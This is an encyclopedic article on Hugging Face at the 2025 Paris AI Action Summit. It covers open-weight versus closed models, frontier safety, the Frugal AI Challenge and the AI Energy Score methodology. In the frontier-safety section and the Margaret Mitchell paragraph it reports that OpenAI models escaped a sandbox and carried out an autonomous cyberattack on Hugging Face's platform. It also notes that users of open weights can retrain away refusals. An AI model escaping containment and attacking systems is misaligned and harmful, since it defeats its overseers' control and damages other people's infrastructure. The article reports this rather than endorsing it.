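# Hugging Face at the 2025 Paris AI Action Summit

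## Hugging Face, the AI summits and the meaning of frontier safety

France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. It was the third in a series of international AI meetings that Britain began in 2023 to discuss safety. Hugging Face, a Franco-American company that runs the largest platform for sharing AI models, brought an energy rating for models and a contest for low-energy AI. It also backed new organisations for public-interest AI and free safety software. The official proceedings gave much less room to the dangers of the most capable models than the earlier summits had. One explanation is that advocates of open-source and public-interest AI, including Hugging Face, helped to push the subject aside. Whether this is right depends partly on what the company is and what it sells, and partly on what "safety" had meant at the earlier meetings.

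### The company

Clément Delangue, Julien Chaumond and Thomas Wolf, three French entrepreneurs living in New York, founded Hugging Face in 2016 and named it after an emoji, as Forlini (2026) recounts in *Hugging Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji*. Their first product was a chatbot, according to the technology news site SiliconANGLE. TIME described the company as Paris-based in a 2023 interview with Delangue, the chief executive, but Hugging Face (2025) called itself a "community-driven U.S. company" in a submission to the White House a month after the Paris summit.

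Hugging Face's main product is the Hub, a website that does for AI models roughly what GitHub does for software. Developers upload trained models, usually with a "model card" that documents each one, and other people download, run and adapt them and publish their own versions. The Hub also holds datasets and small applications. The company maintains Transformers, a free software library that many programs use to load and run models. It has also trained models, including a large language model built with more than 1,000 outside researchers, but its influence in the field comes from hosting other people's work.

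In March 2025 Hugging Face counted 7 million users and more than 1.5 million public models. Hugging Face (2026) later reported that it had reached 13 million users and more than 2 million models during 2025. In September 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA reported more than 18 million users, 3 million models and 500,000 datasets, with more than 200,000 companies using the platform. The model counts overstate the number of distinct models, because many entries are adapted copies of the same few originals.

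Most of this is free to users. The company earns its money from subscriptions and cloud services for AI teams. *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (Deutscher, 2026) describes these as private versions of the Hub for firms that want to keep their models to themselves, and managed computers on which customers can run models. In 2023 Hugging Face raised $235 million at a valuation of $4.5 billion. Salesforce's investment arm led the round, and Google, Amazon, Nvidia, Intel, Qualcomm and IBM joined it. By the time of the Paris summit, its shareholders therefore included several of the largest sellers of chips and cloud computing.

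Nvidia has since agreed to buy the whole company for $12.93 billion. On 4 December 2026 the two companies were still aiming to close the sale in the first half of 2027, subject to regulators' approval, according to *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (EconoTimes, 2026). The US Justice Department is examining whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Hugging Face was independent at the time of the summit in February 2025, and the *Financial Times*, cited by Forlini, reported that during 2025 it refused a $500 million investment from Nvidia to stay independent. Delangue has not confirmed the offer.

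### Open weights, open source and the company's stake in both

A trained model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are adjusted during training until the model does its task well. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, even if the developer has not published the training data and code. Open-source AI is a stricter label for AI released with enough of its parts, and under free enough terms, for others to use, study, change and share it.

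How much a developer must release for an AI model to count as open source is still disputed. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. It requires developers to release the weights, the code and detailed information about the training data, though not always the data themselves. Some free-software advocates find this too lax, while some companies use the term "open source" for models that fall well short of the definition. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) still lists "open-weight and Open Source AI" separately. In its White House submission, Hugging Face similarly distinguished "open-weight" models, which an organisation can run on machines cut off from any network, from "maximally open" ones, whose data and training process outsiders can inspect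 in full.

The distinction between open-weight and fully open releases matters for safety because misusing a model requires only the weights, while working out why it behaves as it does is much easier with the data and code as well. An open-weight release therefore carries most of the risk of full openness but only some of the benefit.

Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models. Each model published on the Hub makes it more useful and attracts users, some of whom will pay for private hosting. A closed model, which customers can reach only through its developer's servers, doesn't add to what the Hub offers. Developers supply the Hub's models for free. Eric Hartford, who made an open-weight model called Dolphin, complained to Forlini that the company "never found a way for us to monetize our creations".

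The company also argues for openness on principle, saying that it spreads power over the technology, lets outsiders check it, and spares small firms and universities from depending on one supplier. Delangue has publicly held this view for years. In 2026, he joined Nvidia's chief executive and more than twenty other companies in a letter urging the US government to support open models and not restrict them (Fortune, 2026). Because principle and revenue both favor openness, it is impossible to tell from the company's statements which one motivates it, so its arguments have to be judged on their merits.

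Still, Hugging Face's commercial interest is narrower than lax safety rules in general. The company benefits when many people publish and adapt models, most of them small and specialised, so it would lose if governments restricted the publication of weights. It has no obvious stake in whether OpenAI or Anthropic must test their closed models for dangerous abilities, and stricter rules for those companies might bring it some customers.

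### What frontier safety covers

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the set changes every few months. Frontier safety is the work of preventing severe harm from these models: help with weapons, large cyberattacks, or loss of human control over them. People in the field test models for dangerous abilities, protect the weights from theft, and decide in advance what a developer must do if a test finds one.

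Openness and frontier safety can conflict. Suppose a developer finds that its new model can coach a person with no laboratory training through making a biological weapon. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can train it to refuse, watch for suspicious requests, close accounts and repair a flaw for every user at once, though none of these controls is perfect. If the developer has published the weights, a user can retrain the model to stop refusing, often at little expense, and run it unmonitored on a private machine. A platform such as the Hub can take the file down or limit who may download it, but it cannot remove copies that people already have.

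The case is hard because the danger depends on the model's "uplift", which is how much more the novice can do with it than with textbooks and search engines alone. If the uplift is small, withholding the weights deprives honest researchers of a useful tool and stops almost nobody, but if it is large, one release may do irreversible harm. In early 2025 the evidence on uplift was limited, and well-informed people interpreted it differently.

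Frontier safety includes risks that are not existential, meaning that they would not cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. An attack that killed ten thousand people, for example, would be a failure of frontier safety but would not threaten the survival of the species. A government can therefore think extinction far-fetched and still want models tested for weapons knowledge. Commentary on the summits often treats frontier safety and existential risk as the same thing. The Washington think tank Brookings, for example, contrasted the "focus on AI safety" at the 2023 and 2024 meetings with a move away from existential risks in Paris, and approved of the move because more urgent risks deserved the attention. That is a reasonable argument for spending less time on extinction, but it leaves open how much time to spend on the risk that AI helps a novice build a weapon.

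Present harms such as bias raise different problems. A hiring system that marks down women's applications does damage today without a frontier model, and the remedies are better data, audits and enforcement of discrimination law. The model that helps make a weapon could still pass every fairness test. Online trust and safety is also a separate field, in which websites find and remove child abuse material, harassment and terrorist propaganda. Its tools mostly inspect what people post, so they are unlikely to catch the novice in the example, who posts nothing. The fields overlap in places. A filter that recognises requests for weapon instructions is useful to any company that runs a chatbot on its own servers, but it offers little protection once a user has the model's weights and can switch the filter off.

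Frontier safety also concerns models from leading closed laboratories such as OpenAI. In July 2026, the company disclosed that its models had escaped a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and carried out an autonomous cyberattack on Hugging Face's platform for open models, as Fortune reported.

### From Bletchley to Paris

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. It kept the event small, capping attendance at 100 people from 30 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The 29 signatories of the non-binding Bletchley Declaration, including the United States, China and the European Union, agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. Those are frontier-safety concerns in the sense given above, and sharing them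 doesn't require a belief in extinction. The governments also supported an international scientific report on the risks, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a public body to test advanced models.

The second summit, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, produced more definite promises. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and France's Mistral, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company agreed to assess its models for severe risks, set thresholds beyond which those risks would be intolerable, and explain how it would keep its models below them. It also agreed not to develop or release any model that it could not keep below the thresholds. The commitments were voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds. Hugging Face, which mainly distributes other developers' models,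 did not sign.

The Seoul summit also set an agenda for Paris. The companies had promised to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union had agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risk, such as a model's ability to help someone acquire chemical or biological weapons, and to develop proposals before the Paris meeting. Bengio's group had published an interim report before Seoul and still had to deliver the full one. People who cared about frontier safety therefore had reason to expect the Paris summit to examine the companies' frameworks and bring governments closer to agreement on when a model is too dangerous to release.

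France, which wanted a summit about investment, public benefit and access as well as risk, organised the meeting around five themes:

- public-interest AI
- the future of work
- innovation and culture
- trust in AI
- global governance of AI

Frontier safety fell mainly under the summit's trust theme, alongside other questions of security and reliability, while environmental sustainability was addressed throughout the programme. The scale also changed, with CSIS counting more than 1,000 participants from more than 100 countries. CSIS described the summit as a move from "an exclusive focus on safety" to a focus on action, meaning the adoption of AI. "Exclusive" is too strong for the earlier Seoul summit, where the agenda had already begun to widen and leaders signed a declaration for "safe, innovative and inclusive AI".

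### What Hugging Face's people had said about existential risk

Public argument over the risk of extinction from AI peaked in 2023. In May of that year, many prominent researchers and the heads of several leading laboratories signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranked this risk with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Three weeks later, Delangue testified before the science committee of the US House of Representatives. *Written Testimony of Clement Delangue* (Delangue, 2023) did not mention extinction. Delangue argued that openness improves safety because researchers can audit and repair systems they can examine, but he conceded that a fully open system "can attract malicious actors". To address this, he proposed documentation, limits on access to sensitive models, and community moderation. His examples of effects that needed better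 measurement were bias and environmental impact.

TIME suggested to Delangue that advanced AI might be safer in few hands. He answered that the biggest risk was to have "power and understanding concentrated in the hands of a few", and added that regulators cannot regulate what they cannot see into. This is a serious argument about companies and governments, but it does not address the hard case of a dangerous model, which wider distribution would put within a novice's reach.

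Margaret Mitchell, the company's chief ethics scientist, went further than Delangue. TIME's 2023 profile *Margaret Mitchell* summarised her view that AI is less powerful than many people claim, and that talk of it ending the world helps the companies promoting it. Asked in an interview with TIME what kept her up at night, she pointed less to the technology than to the culture producing it. In *Opening Thoughts of Margaret Mitchell* (2023), she told Democratic members of Congress that trying to predict every harm from an AI system was like catching fish in the sea with bare hands. Her doubt about capability, if correct, would weaken the case for frontier safety as well as the case for existential risk, since a model too weak to threaten humanity might also be too weak to teach someone to make weapons. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face's platform is evidence against that doubt. Her point about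 who profits from talk of doom could be true even if AI systems are very powerful.

Sasha Luccioni, the company's climate lead and later a central figure in its energy rating, argued in her 2023 TED talk *AI Is Dangerous, But Not For The Reasons You Think* that the harms AI already does should take priority over more speculative future ones. The present harms she described were energy use and carbon emissions, the unlicensed use of artists' work, and bias. One can accept that ordering without sharing Mitchell's low estimate of what the models can do. Her argument is also the most relevant to a summit, because ministers have two days and each subject on the programme takes time from the others.

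## What Hugging Face did in Paris

Both of Hugging Face's projects in the summit's official programme were about the energy that AI uses, which is also Luccioni's subject. Delangue spoke on the main stage, colleagues spoke elsewhere in the city, and the company co-hosted a party.

These roles carry very different amounts of influence. Organisers decide what a summit discusses, and advisers can argue for their views before the agenda is settled. Selected projects get a stand in a programme that someone else designed. Partners collaborate on a piece of work, signatories endorse a text, speakers briefly address an audience, and guests attend. A role as organiser or adviser would be the clearest evidence that Hugging Face helped to change the summit's direction.

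Hugging Face's clearest official role at the summit was as a selected project, a status it won in two separate competitions. It did not organise the summit, which France and India co-chaired, according to *Reflections on the 2025 AI Action Summit* by OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software and took part. The second day included a separate Business Day at Station F, a start-up campus in Paris. *AI Action Summit Comes to STATION F*, by the campus's director (Varza, 2025), lists the day's organisers as Station F and four other French organisations, Bpifrance, Numeum, France Digitale and La French Tech.

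### How the projects got in

France 2030, the French state's €54 billion investment programme, launched the Convergence AI challenges in late November 2024, a little over two months before the summit. The projects included prize contests, databases, medical prototypes and a firefighting robot. More than 100 applications came in over four business days, and a jury from several ministries picked 35, according to *France 2030* (2025), a French government press release of 10 February. The release does not list the jurors or their selection criteria.

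Applicants had four days to apply and about two months to deliver, so those with work already under way had an advantage. Several of the 35 projects had still not started when the government announced their "concrete results". Hugging Face was better placed because it already had a pilot version of its energy rating.

Two of the 35 were Hugging Face's. One was the AI Energy Score, a rating that compares how much energy models use on the same task. Hugging Face entered it with Cohere, Meta, Salesforce and Carnegie Mellon University, and the government listed it among the programme's ten major results. The other was the Frugal AI Challenge, a contest for low-energy models. Hugging Face, the volunteer network Data for Good and the French ecology ministry had launched it in December 2024, according to the Sustainable AI Coalition's *Frugal AI challenge*.

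The government said the aim of all 35 projects was to "increase AI acceptance" in the sectors furthest from the technology. Projects that make AI cheaper to run and less wasteful fit that aim well. But the jury also chose a frontier safety project by Apollo Research, which tested whether frontier models can manipulate their users.

Hugging Face's two selected projects got fairly modest exposure. The French government's *France 2030 & IA* (2025), a programme published on 7 February, lists five projects to pitch on the central stage of the Grand Palais, the exhibition hall that housed the summit. Neither of Hugging Face's projects was among them. The Frugal AI Challenge had a stand at the Grand Palais on 10 February, and the next day it shared a 40-minute prize-giving at Station F with six other contests.

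The Paris Peace Forum, a non-profit that holds an annual conference on international problems, ran the second competition and chose 50 projects to show at the summit, including OpenMined's. Hugging Face's entry, listed on the Forum's *AI Energy Star Ratings* (2025) page, was the AI Energy Score under another name, with the same four partners. The company was therefore selected three times with two projects. In its application, it wrote that acceptance would provide "a global platform to drive adoption of this standard", which suggests that it wanted an audience for its rating.

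### Who spoke, and where

Delangue attended the summit. The business news site Maddyness (2025) had listed him among the expected participants. According to OpenMined, he was on a panel about how to make public-interest AI resilient and open, held at the Grand Palais towards the end of 10 February. He appeared alongside Vilas Dhar of the McGovern Foundation and Janet Haven of the research institute Data & Society. Martin Tisné, the summit's envoy for public-interest AI, moderated.

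Luccioni had a busier week. On 10 February she was due on a panel about sustainable AI with the heads of the oil company TotalEnergies and the data company Amini and an executive of the insurer AXA. Project Syndicate, an opinion publisher, lists the panel in *AI Action Summit*, the agenda for an event it broadcast from inside the summit. OpenMined describes an earlier session on the same agenda as part of the day's main programme, so the panel was probably closer to the official proceedings than most side events. On 11 February she was to speak about democracy and social justice at the École normale supérieure (ENS), a Paris university, according to its speaker page, *Sasha Luccioni*. She also advertised a side event on sustainable AI, run by the team behind the Frugal AI Challenge, in *Call for participation* (Luccioni, 2025).

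She made her fullest public statement of that week in a France 24 television interview on 8 February, *Paris AI Summit* (2025). She argued that huge models are harder to study, which makes their biases harder to find, and cost more to run, so fewer people can afford them. Asked about a planned data-centre deal between France and the United Arab Emirates, she granted that French electricity is low-carbon. But she mildly criticised her hosts, saying that the emphasis on "sovereign compute", meaning data centres that each country owns, often conflicts with sustainability. The next evening President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI.

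The agenda for a side event on 6 February, Partnership on AI's *Developing an AI Assurance and Accountability Ecosystem*, lists Irene Solaiman, who led Hugging Face's policy work, on a panel about audits for open models. The event was by invitation only, according to the OECD. Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for the summit, was to give a keynote. Of these appearances, Solaiman's panel came closest to the hard case of a dangerous open-weight model, though an audit can cover many other things.

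The same programmes and accounts do not list Thomas Wolf, the company's co-founder; Margaret Mitchell; Yacine Jernite, who led its work on machine learning and society; or Giada Pistilli, its principal ethicist. Any of them might still have been in Paris, where the Business Day alone had a 17-page list of speakers.

On the evening of 11 February, Hugging Face co-hosted a party at Station F with OpenAI and H Company, a French start-up that builds AI agents. The chipmaker AMD and the software company SAP supported the event. The party suggests that Hugging Face was not an outsider to the big laboratories, though it is weak evidence that they shared a policy.

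In *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (Inria, 2025), an official of Inria, France's national computing research institute, said the institute would publish a ranking of language models in French with Hugging Face and three state bodies: the office that coordinates national AI policy, the national testing laboratory and the public supercomputing agency. One of the tests would use questions from the baccalauréat, the French school-leaving exam. Inria presented the ranking under the summit's trust theme, though it measured how well models perform in French, not whether they are dangerous.

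| Role | Hugging Face's activity | Date (2025) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser of the summit | None | – | OpenMined; Varza |
| Adviser to the summit | None named in the official releases | – | French government |
| Organiser of a contest | Frugal AI Challenge, with Data for Good and the ecology ministry | January to 11 February | Sustainable AI Coalition |
| Organiser of a side event | Sustainable AI, with the contest's team | Summit week | Luccioni |
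| Selected project | Frugal AI Challenge, as a Convergence AI challenge | 10 and 11 February | French government |
| Selected project | AI Energy Score, as a Convergence AI challenge | 10 February | French government |
| Selected project | The same rating, as a Paris Peace Forum project | Summit week | Paris Peace Forum |
| Partner | French-language model ranking | Planned at the time | Inria |
| Partner | Party at Station F | 11 February | Varza; Maddyness |
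| Speaker | Delangue, public-interest AI panel | 10 February | OpenMined |
| Speaker | Luccioni, sustainable AI panel | 10 February | Project Syndicate |
| Speaker | Luccioni, democracy and social justice session | 11 February | ENS |
| Speaker | Solaiman, panel on audits for open models | 6 February | Partnership on AI |
| Guest | Delangue, among the listed participants | 10 February | Maddyness |

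Most of these entries come from programmes the organisers published in advance, so they record what was planned. Delangue's panel is an exception, because OpenMined wrote about it afterwards. Hugging Face also backed Current AI and ROOST, which both launched that week. Industry leaders supported Current AI in an open letter, and ROOST is a non-profit for free safety software.

### The Frugal AI Challenge

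The Frugal AI Challenge judged entries on electricity use as well as accuracy. Machine-learning contests usually rank entries by accuracy alone, which favours whoever can afford the largest model. "Frugal AI" is the French policy term for AI that does a job with as little energy and material as possible. Sources differ on who launched the contest. EURECOM, a graduate school and research centre on the French Riviera, says the ministry launched it and Hugging Face organised it, while the Sustainable AI Coalition credits all the partners with the launch. In both accounts, part of the host government worked directly on the project.

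The Frugal AI Challenge had three tasks, each with a sponsor that needed the result. Hugging Face's *Announcing the winners of the Frugal AI Challenge* explains why each task called for a small model.

The text task was to detect false claims about climate change. QuotaClimat, a French campaign group, wants to measure how often such claims appear in thousands of hours of television and radio transcripts and give the figures to regulators. Sending all that text to a commercial model could take hundreds of hours and cost thousands of dollars. Entrants had to sort passages into seven types of claim, such as "it is not happening", "humans are not the cause" and "the science is unreliable", and an eighth class for passages that contained none of them.

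The image task was to spot early signs of wildfire smoke in pictures from forest cameras. Pyronear, which sponsored the task, runs its detector on a Raspberry Pi, a computer about the size of a bank card, in places with no internet connection. The audio task, from the conservation group Rainforest Connection, was to detect the sound of illegal logging in forest recordings, also on equipment that works offline.

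The case for small models was mostly practical. QuotaClimat could not afford a large model, and the other two sponsors had nowhere to run one. The organisers also had broader reasons, including limited supplies of energy and water and a wish to challenge the assumption that bigger models are better. None of this bears on frontier safety, because a smoke-detection model that fits on a Raspberry Pi has no dangerous general abilities to test.

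Entrants built their models during January and submitted them by the end of the month. The organisers scored accuracy on test examples that entrants had never seen. They measured energy with CodeCarbon, a free program that estimates how much electricity a computer uses to run a piece of code and converts the result into carbon emissions based on the local grid's mix of power stations. The same model uses different amounts of energy on different machines, so a fair comparison needs identical hardware. In the contest forum thread *Problem with submissions*, the organisers said that the public rankings were for information only and that they would rerun every final entry themselves, on the same hardware and with the private data.

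It is unclear whether the energy figure covered training as well as inference. Hugging Face's announcement says it covered both, but the forum describes a rerun of each entry's evaluation, which would capture only inference. The announcement also gives no formula for weighing accuracy against energy. According to slides by the team that won the text task (Peskine, Troncy and Papotti, *EURECOM at FrugalAI Challenge*), the organisers reviewed the entries by hand, so the scoring presumably involved some judgement.

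About 400 people from more than ten countries signed up, and the organisers received 64 final submissions across the three tasks. There may have been fewer than 64 teams, because a team could enter several models. "Consulting for Good" won the image task, "The Quefrency Guardian" won the audio task, and Peskine and colleagues from EURECOM won the text task.

Their method has two steps, which EURECOM's *Frugal Ai Challenge Participation*, the team's code repository, sets out. First, an existing language model turns each passage into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The team did not retrain this model. Second, a very small neural network takes the list and chooses one of the eight classes. Only the small network needs training, and that takes little time or power. The usual alternative is to retrain an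 entire language model for the task, and the team tried that as well:

| Method | Accuracy | Energy (watt-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-large, retrained | 75.8% | 2.787 |
| CT-BERT, retrained | 75.3% | 1.917 |
| gte-base, retrained | 72.6% | 0.741 |
| Embedding plus a support vector machine (an older type of classifier) | 71.3% | 0.182 |
| Embedding plus a small network (the winner) | 70.5% | 0.013 |

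The winning method was 5.3 percentage points less accurate than the most accurate one but used about 1/220 of the energy. The most accurate method used only as much energy as a ten-watt bulb uses in about 17 minutes, and the winner used less than the bulb uses in five seconds. The saving therefore matters only to someone who repeats the job at great scale, as QuotaClimat would.

The ratio of 220 is probably too high, however. These are the team's own unofficial results, and it is unclear from the repository whether the energy figure includes the first step. The language model listed for that step has more than 300 million parameters, about as many as CT-BERT, which used nearly two watt-hours on the same data, so running it should use far more than 0.013 watt-hours. The small network is listed as having 64,000 parameters, but the layers described in the repository would hold about 103,000.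 The lower number fits an embedding of 384 numbers, which suggests that the team may have measured a version with a smaller language model. In either case, it is doubtful that the published figure reflects the whole system's energy use.

The lost accuracy could matter too. On passages that contained no false climate claim, the winner scored 72%, against 78% for ModernBERT-large. If that score is the share of passages labelled correctly, as seems likely, the winner would wrongly label more than a quarter of these passages as containing a false claim. Most of what television and radio broadcast contains no such claim, so QuotaClimat would need people or a second model to check the results before giving them to a regulator.

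The audio winner used no neural network. In *Quefrency Guardian*, tlmk22 explains that the program measures how much energy a short recording has at each pitch, looks for the regular spacing between peaks that is characteristic of an engine, and passes the measurements to a set of decision trees. ("Quefrency", an anagram of "frequency", is the engineers' term for that spacing.) The program reached 95% accuracy, with a false-positive rate of 4.5%, using 0.21 watt-hours. That is a strong result in a contest, but if the program classified every three-second clip from a microphone in an empty forest separately, it would process 1,200 clips an hour and raise about 54 false alarms. A working system would have to wait for several detections in a row before raising an alarm.

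Hugging Face said it would publish the data and evaluation criteria for others to use. Other organisers have since continued the idea of an efficiency contest. In July 2026 the consultancy Wavestone (2026) announced that it had won a category for large language models in the Resilient AI Challenge, which it attributes to the sustainable AI coalition, the French and Indian governments and UNESCO. By including large language models, the later contest moved closer to the systems that use the most energy.

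### What the company told governments in writing

None of the 36 policy submissions that Hugging Face lists up to March 2026 is addressed to the Paris summit or its organisers. They appear under headings for the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom. One, from October 2023, went to the French data-protection authority, CNIL.

The list shows that in the months around the summit, Hugging Face sent its comments on rules for the most capable models to Brussels and Washington. In September and October 2024 it answered American consultations on the misuse of powerful models and on reporting requirements for developers of the most advanced ones. Between November 2024 and March 2025 it commented on all three drafts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, with a separate paper on "systemic risks", the EU's legal term for large-scale harms from the most capable models.

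That is some evidence against a formal campaign to change the Paris agenda. A company that publishes its answers to minor technical consultations would probably have published a paper on the summit if it had written one. But most of the items are replies to official requests for comment. The list would not include meetings, telephone calls or conversations after a panel, so it cannot rule out informal influence. Hugging Face had opportunities for all of these because it was running a contest with a French ministry and preparing a model ranking with state agencies, but these contacts are not proof of influence. The joint work that Hugging Face and the French state made public concerned energy use and performance in French.

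## The AI Energy Score: how it measures and rates models

The AI Energy Score measures how much electricity a trained model uses to process a fixed set of requests, and converts the result into a rating of one to five stars. The idea comes from the energy labels on household appliances, which let shoppers compare products without technical knowledge.

### What the score covers

The score covers inference (running a trained model) but not training. The project's documentation, Hugging Face's *AI Energy Score*, explains why. Training is one long job whose energy use is fairly easy to calculate, although outsiders usually have to trust the developer's data. Inference is harder to compare because it depends on the hardware, the software settings and how people use the model.

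The project reports its results in watt-hours per 1,000 requests. A watt-hour is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour. This measures a model's efficiency at a given task, but carbon emissions also depend on how the local grid generates its power, and water use on how the data centre cools its machines. Total energy demand also depends on how many requests people send, so a more efficient model lowers it only if people don't use the model correspondingly more. Hugging Face cites estimates that AI used about 100 terawatt-hours (100 trillion watt-hours) worldwide in 2025 and could, in the worst case, use 1,370 terawatt-hours by 2035.

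### How the test works

The project began with ten of the most popular tasks on the Hub. Five involve text: generating it, summarising it, classifying it, finding the answer to a question in a passage, and judging how similar two sentences are. Four involve images, and one is speech recognition. For each task, the team took 1,000 examples in equal parts from three existing datasets. The text-generation set mixes encyclopedia articles, web pages and chatbot conversations. It contains about 369,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), or roughly 369 per example.

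Every official test runs on Nvidia's H100, a data-centre graphics chip (GPU) with 80 gigabytes of memory. The model processes the 1,000 requests ten times, and the project averages the totals. CodeCarbon, the meter also used in the Frugal AI Challenge, gets the chip's energy use from Nvidia's monitoring tool. The energy used to prepare the input, read it, and produce the answer piece by piece is recorded separately, and the score is the sum of the three.

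CodeCarbon also measures the energy used by the computer's CPU and memory. The project publishes those figures but leaves them out of the score. It explains that every test uses the same GPU, so differences in GPU energy come from the models. The score also excludes networking, storage and cooling.

Two more settings affect the result. One is precision, the number of bits used to store each of the model's parameters. The project uses 32 bits for most tasks but 16 for text generation, because the team had too few GPUs to run the largest models at 32. The other is batch size, the number of requests the chip handles at once. The project sets it to one for every model, which makes the tests uniform but doesn't reflect how a busy commercial service runs.

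Text-generation models vary so much in size that the project sorts them into three classes and awards stars within each. Class A models can run on a single consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, class B models need one H100, and class C models need several. The documentation lists upper limits of 20 billion parameters for class A and 66 billion for class B. Both limits look about twice as high as they should be. At 16 bits, each parameter takes two bytes, so 66 billion parameters need 132 gigabytes, far more than an H100 holds. With the documentation's 20% allowance for other memory needs, the largest model that fits has about 33 billion parameters.

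### From watt-hours to stars

The project awards stars by dividing the range between the lowest and highest energy figures for a task into five equal bands. Models in the lowest band get five stars and models in the highest get one. The documentation also describes the one-star group as the 20% of models that use the most energy, which would be a different rule, but the published stars fit the equal bands.

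Speech recognition is a convenient example. The AI Energy Score leaderboard lists 13 speech models, which used between 0.62 and 86.68 watt-hours per 1,000 recordings. Each band is therefore (86.68 − 0.62) ÷ 5, or about 17.2 watt-hours wide, and a model gets five stars if it uses less than about 17.8. OpenAI's open-weight speech model, Whisper, comes in several sizes:

| | Whisper-tiny | Whisper-large-v3 |
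|---|---|---|
| GPU energy per 1,000 recordings | 13.44 Wh | 86.68 Wh |
| Stars | 5 | 1 |
| GPU energy per day at a million recordings a day | 13.44 kWh | 86.68 kWh |
| GPU energy per year at that rate | 4,906 kWh | 31,638 kWh |

A service of that size would save about 26,700 kilowatt-hours a year by switching to the small Whisper model. *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* (Adolf, 2026) puts a German household's annual use at 3,000 to 3,500 kilowatt-hours, so the saving would supply about eight homes. The service's transcripts would contain more mistakes, however.

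To estimate the full energy use, the documentation gives a formula:

Total = (GPU + processor + memory + networking + storage) × PUE

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of all the energy a data centre uses to the energy that reaches its computers. The US average is 1.45, according to Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*, a later project by the score's two leaders. At that PUE, if the other components together use half as much energy as the GPU, the large Whisper uses 86.68 × 1.5 × 1.45, or about 189 kilowatt-hours a day. If the electricity comes from an efficient gas plant that emits 402 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the service emits about 76 kilograms a day.

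Because the bands are equal, one model that uses far more energy than the rest stretches the scale and raises the rating of nearly every model below it. Nine of the 13 speech models have five stars, including Whisper-tiny and a model that uses less than a twentieth as much energy. In question answering, 15 of 18 models have five stars. One of them, T5-base, uses roughly 600 times as much energy as the most efficient model. It has five stars because the largest model in its family, T5-11b, uses five times as much again. Without T5-11b on the list, T5-base would drop to four stars and T5-large would fall from three to one.

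Fixed thresholds would avoid this problem, but they would go out of date as models improved. Hugging Face chose a relative scale and promised to recalculate every rating about twice a year. The December 2025 leaderboard does not appear to follow that rule. In class A, Microsoft's Phi-4, tested in February, used 28.74 watt-hours per 1,000 requests and has one star, while Google's Gemma 3 4B, tested in December, used 34.39 and has four. The stars match two separate scales, one for each round of tests, so a buyer who compares a February rating with a December one may choose the model that uses more energy.

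### Testing a closed model

The project tests open-weight models itself. At launch, a portal ran the benchmark automatically after someone entered a model's name. The instructions on AI Energy Score's *Submission Portal* are now to post a request instead.

Hugging Face lets companies that keep their models' weights secret run the test without the weights leaving their machines. It supplies a container, a software package that holds the benchmark, the energy meter and everything else needed to run them. The company runs the container on its own H100s, where a script checks the hardware, and then uploads the log files the container produces.

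The project therefore has to trust the logs. Ecosyste.ms' *AI Energy Score*, a copy of the introduction to the project's code, reproduces the terms. The company agrees to let the project publish the energy figures, and confirms that it has not altered the logs and that the model it tested is representative of the one its customers use. Hugging Face argues that this meets the usual standard for energy ratings, but it is weaker than a test by an outsider. Developers can compress a model by storing its parameters less precisely, which saves energy and can make its answers worse. A dishonest company could submit logs from a heavily compressed version and sell a better one.

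Some of the most widely used models also face a technical obstacle. A model must work with one of two Hugging Face software libraries and run on H100s. Google serves its Gemini models on chips of its own design, so even if it wanted to submit Gemini, it could not do so in the form its customers use.

### The launch, and whose project it was

The rating took longer to build than planned. An early project page, Hugging Face's *AI Energy Star Rating Project*, gave a schedule running from February 2024 to a launch in April. The project's members included Luccioni and Jernite of Hugging Face, Sara Hooker of the Canadian AI company Cohere, and Carole-Jean Wu of Meta. Luccioni was promoting the idea by June 2024, in a podcast interview, TWIML's *Energy Star Ratings for AI Models with Sasha Luccioni* (2024). The name in Hugging Face's Paris Peace Forum application, "AI Energy Star Ratings", came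 from the US Environmental Protection Agency's Energy Star label. A second project page, under the new name *AI Energy Score*, added Boris Gamazaychikov, who led Salesforce's work on AI and sustainability, and Emma Strubell of Carnegie Mellon University.

The AI Energy Score launched publicly during the summit. Hugging Face's *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings* (2025), published on 11 February, counted 166 models across the ten tasks, and Salesforce gave the same number. The French government had announced "over 200" the day before, and Stone's *AI Energy Score*, an article for the news site BusinessGreen, also reported more than 200. The higher figure may come from advance publicity, or from counting a model once for every task it performs.

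The partners also gave different impressions of whose project it was. The Paris Peace Forum listed it as Hugging Face's. Hugging Face described Salesforce and Cohere as its partners. Salesforce put its name first in its press release, used much of it to promote its Agentforce product, and included praise from Bruno Bonnell, the official in charge of France 2030. BusinessGreen's headline then called the score Salesforce's new benchmark. The French government listed the score under the heading "AI à la française", although Salesforce, Meta and Carnegie Mellon are American.

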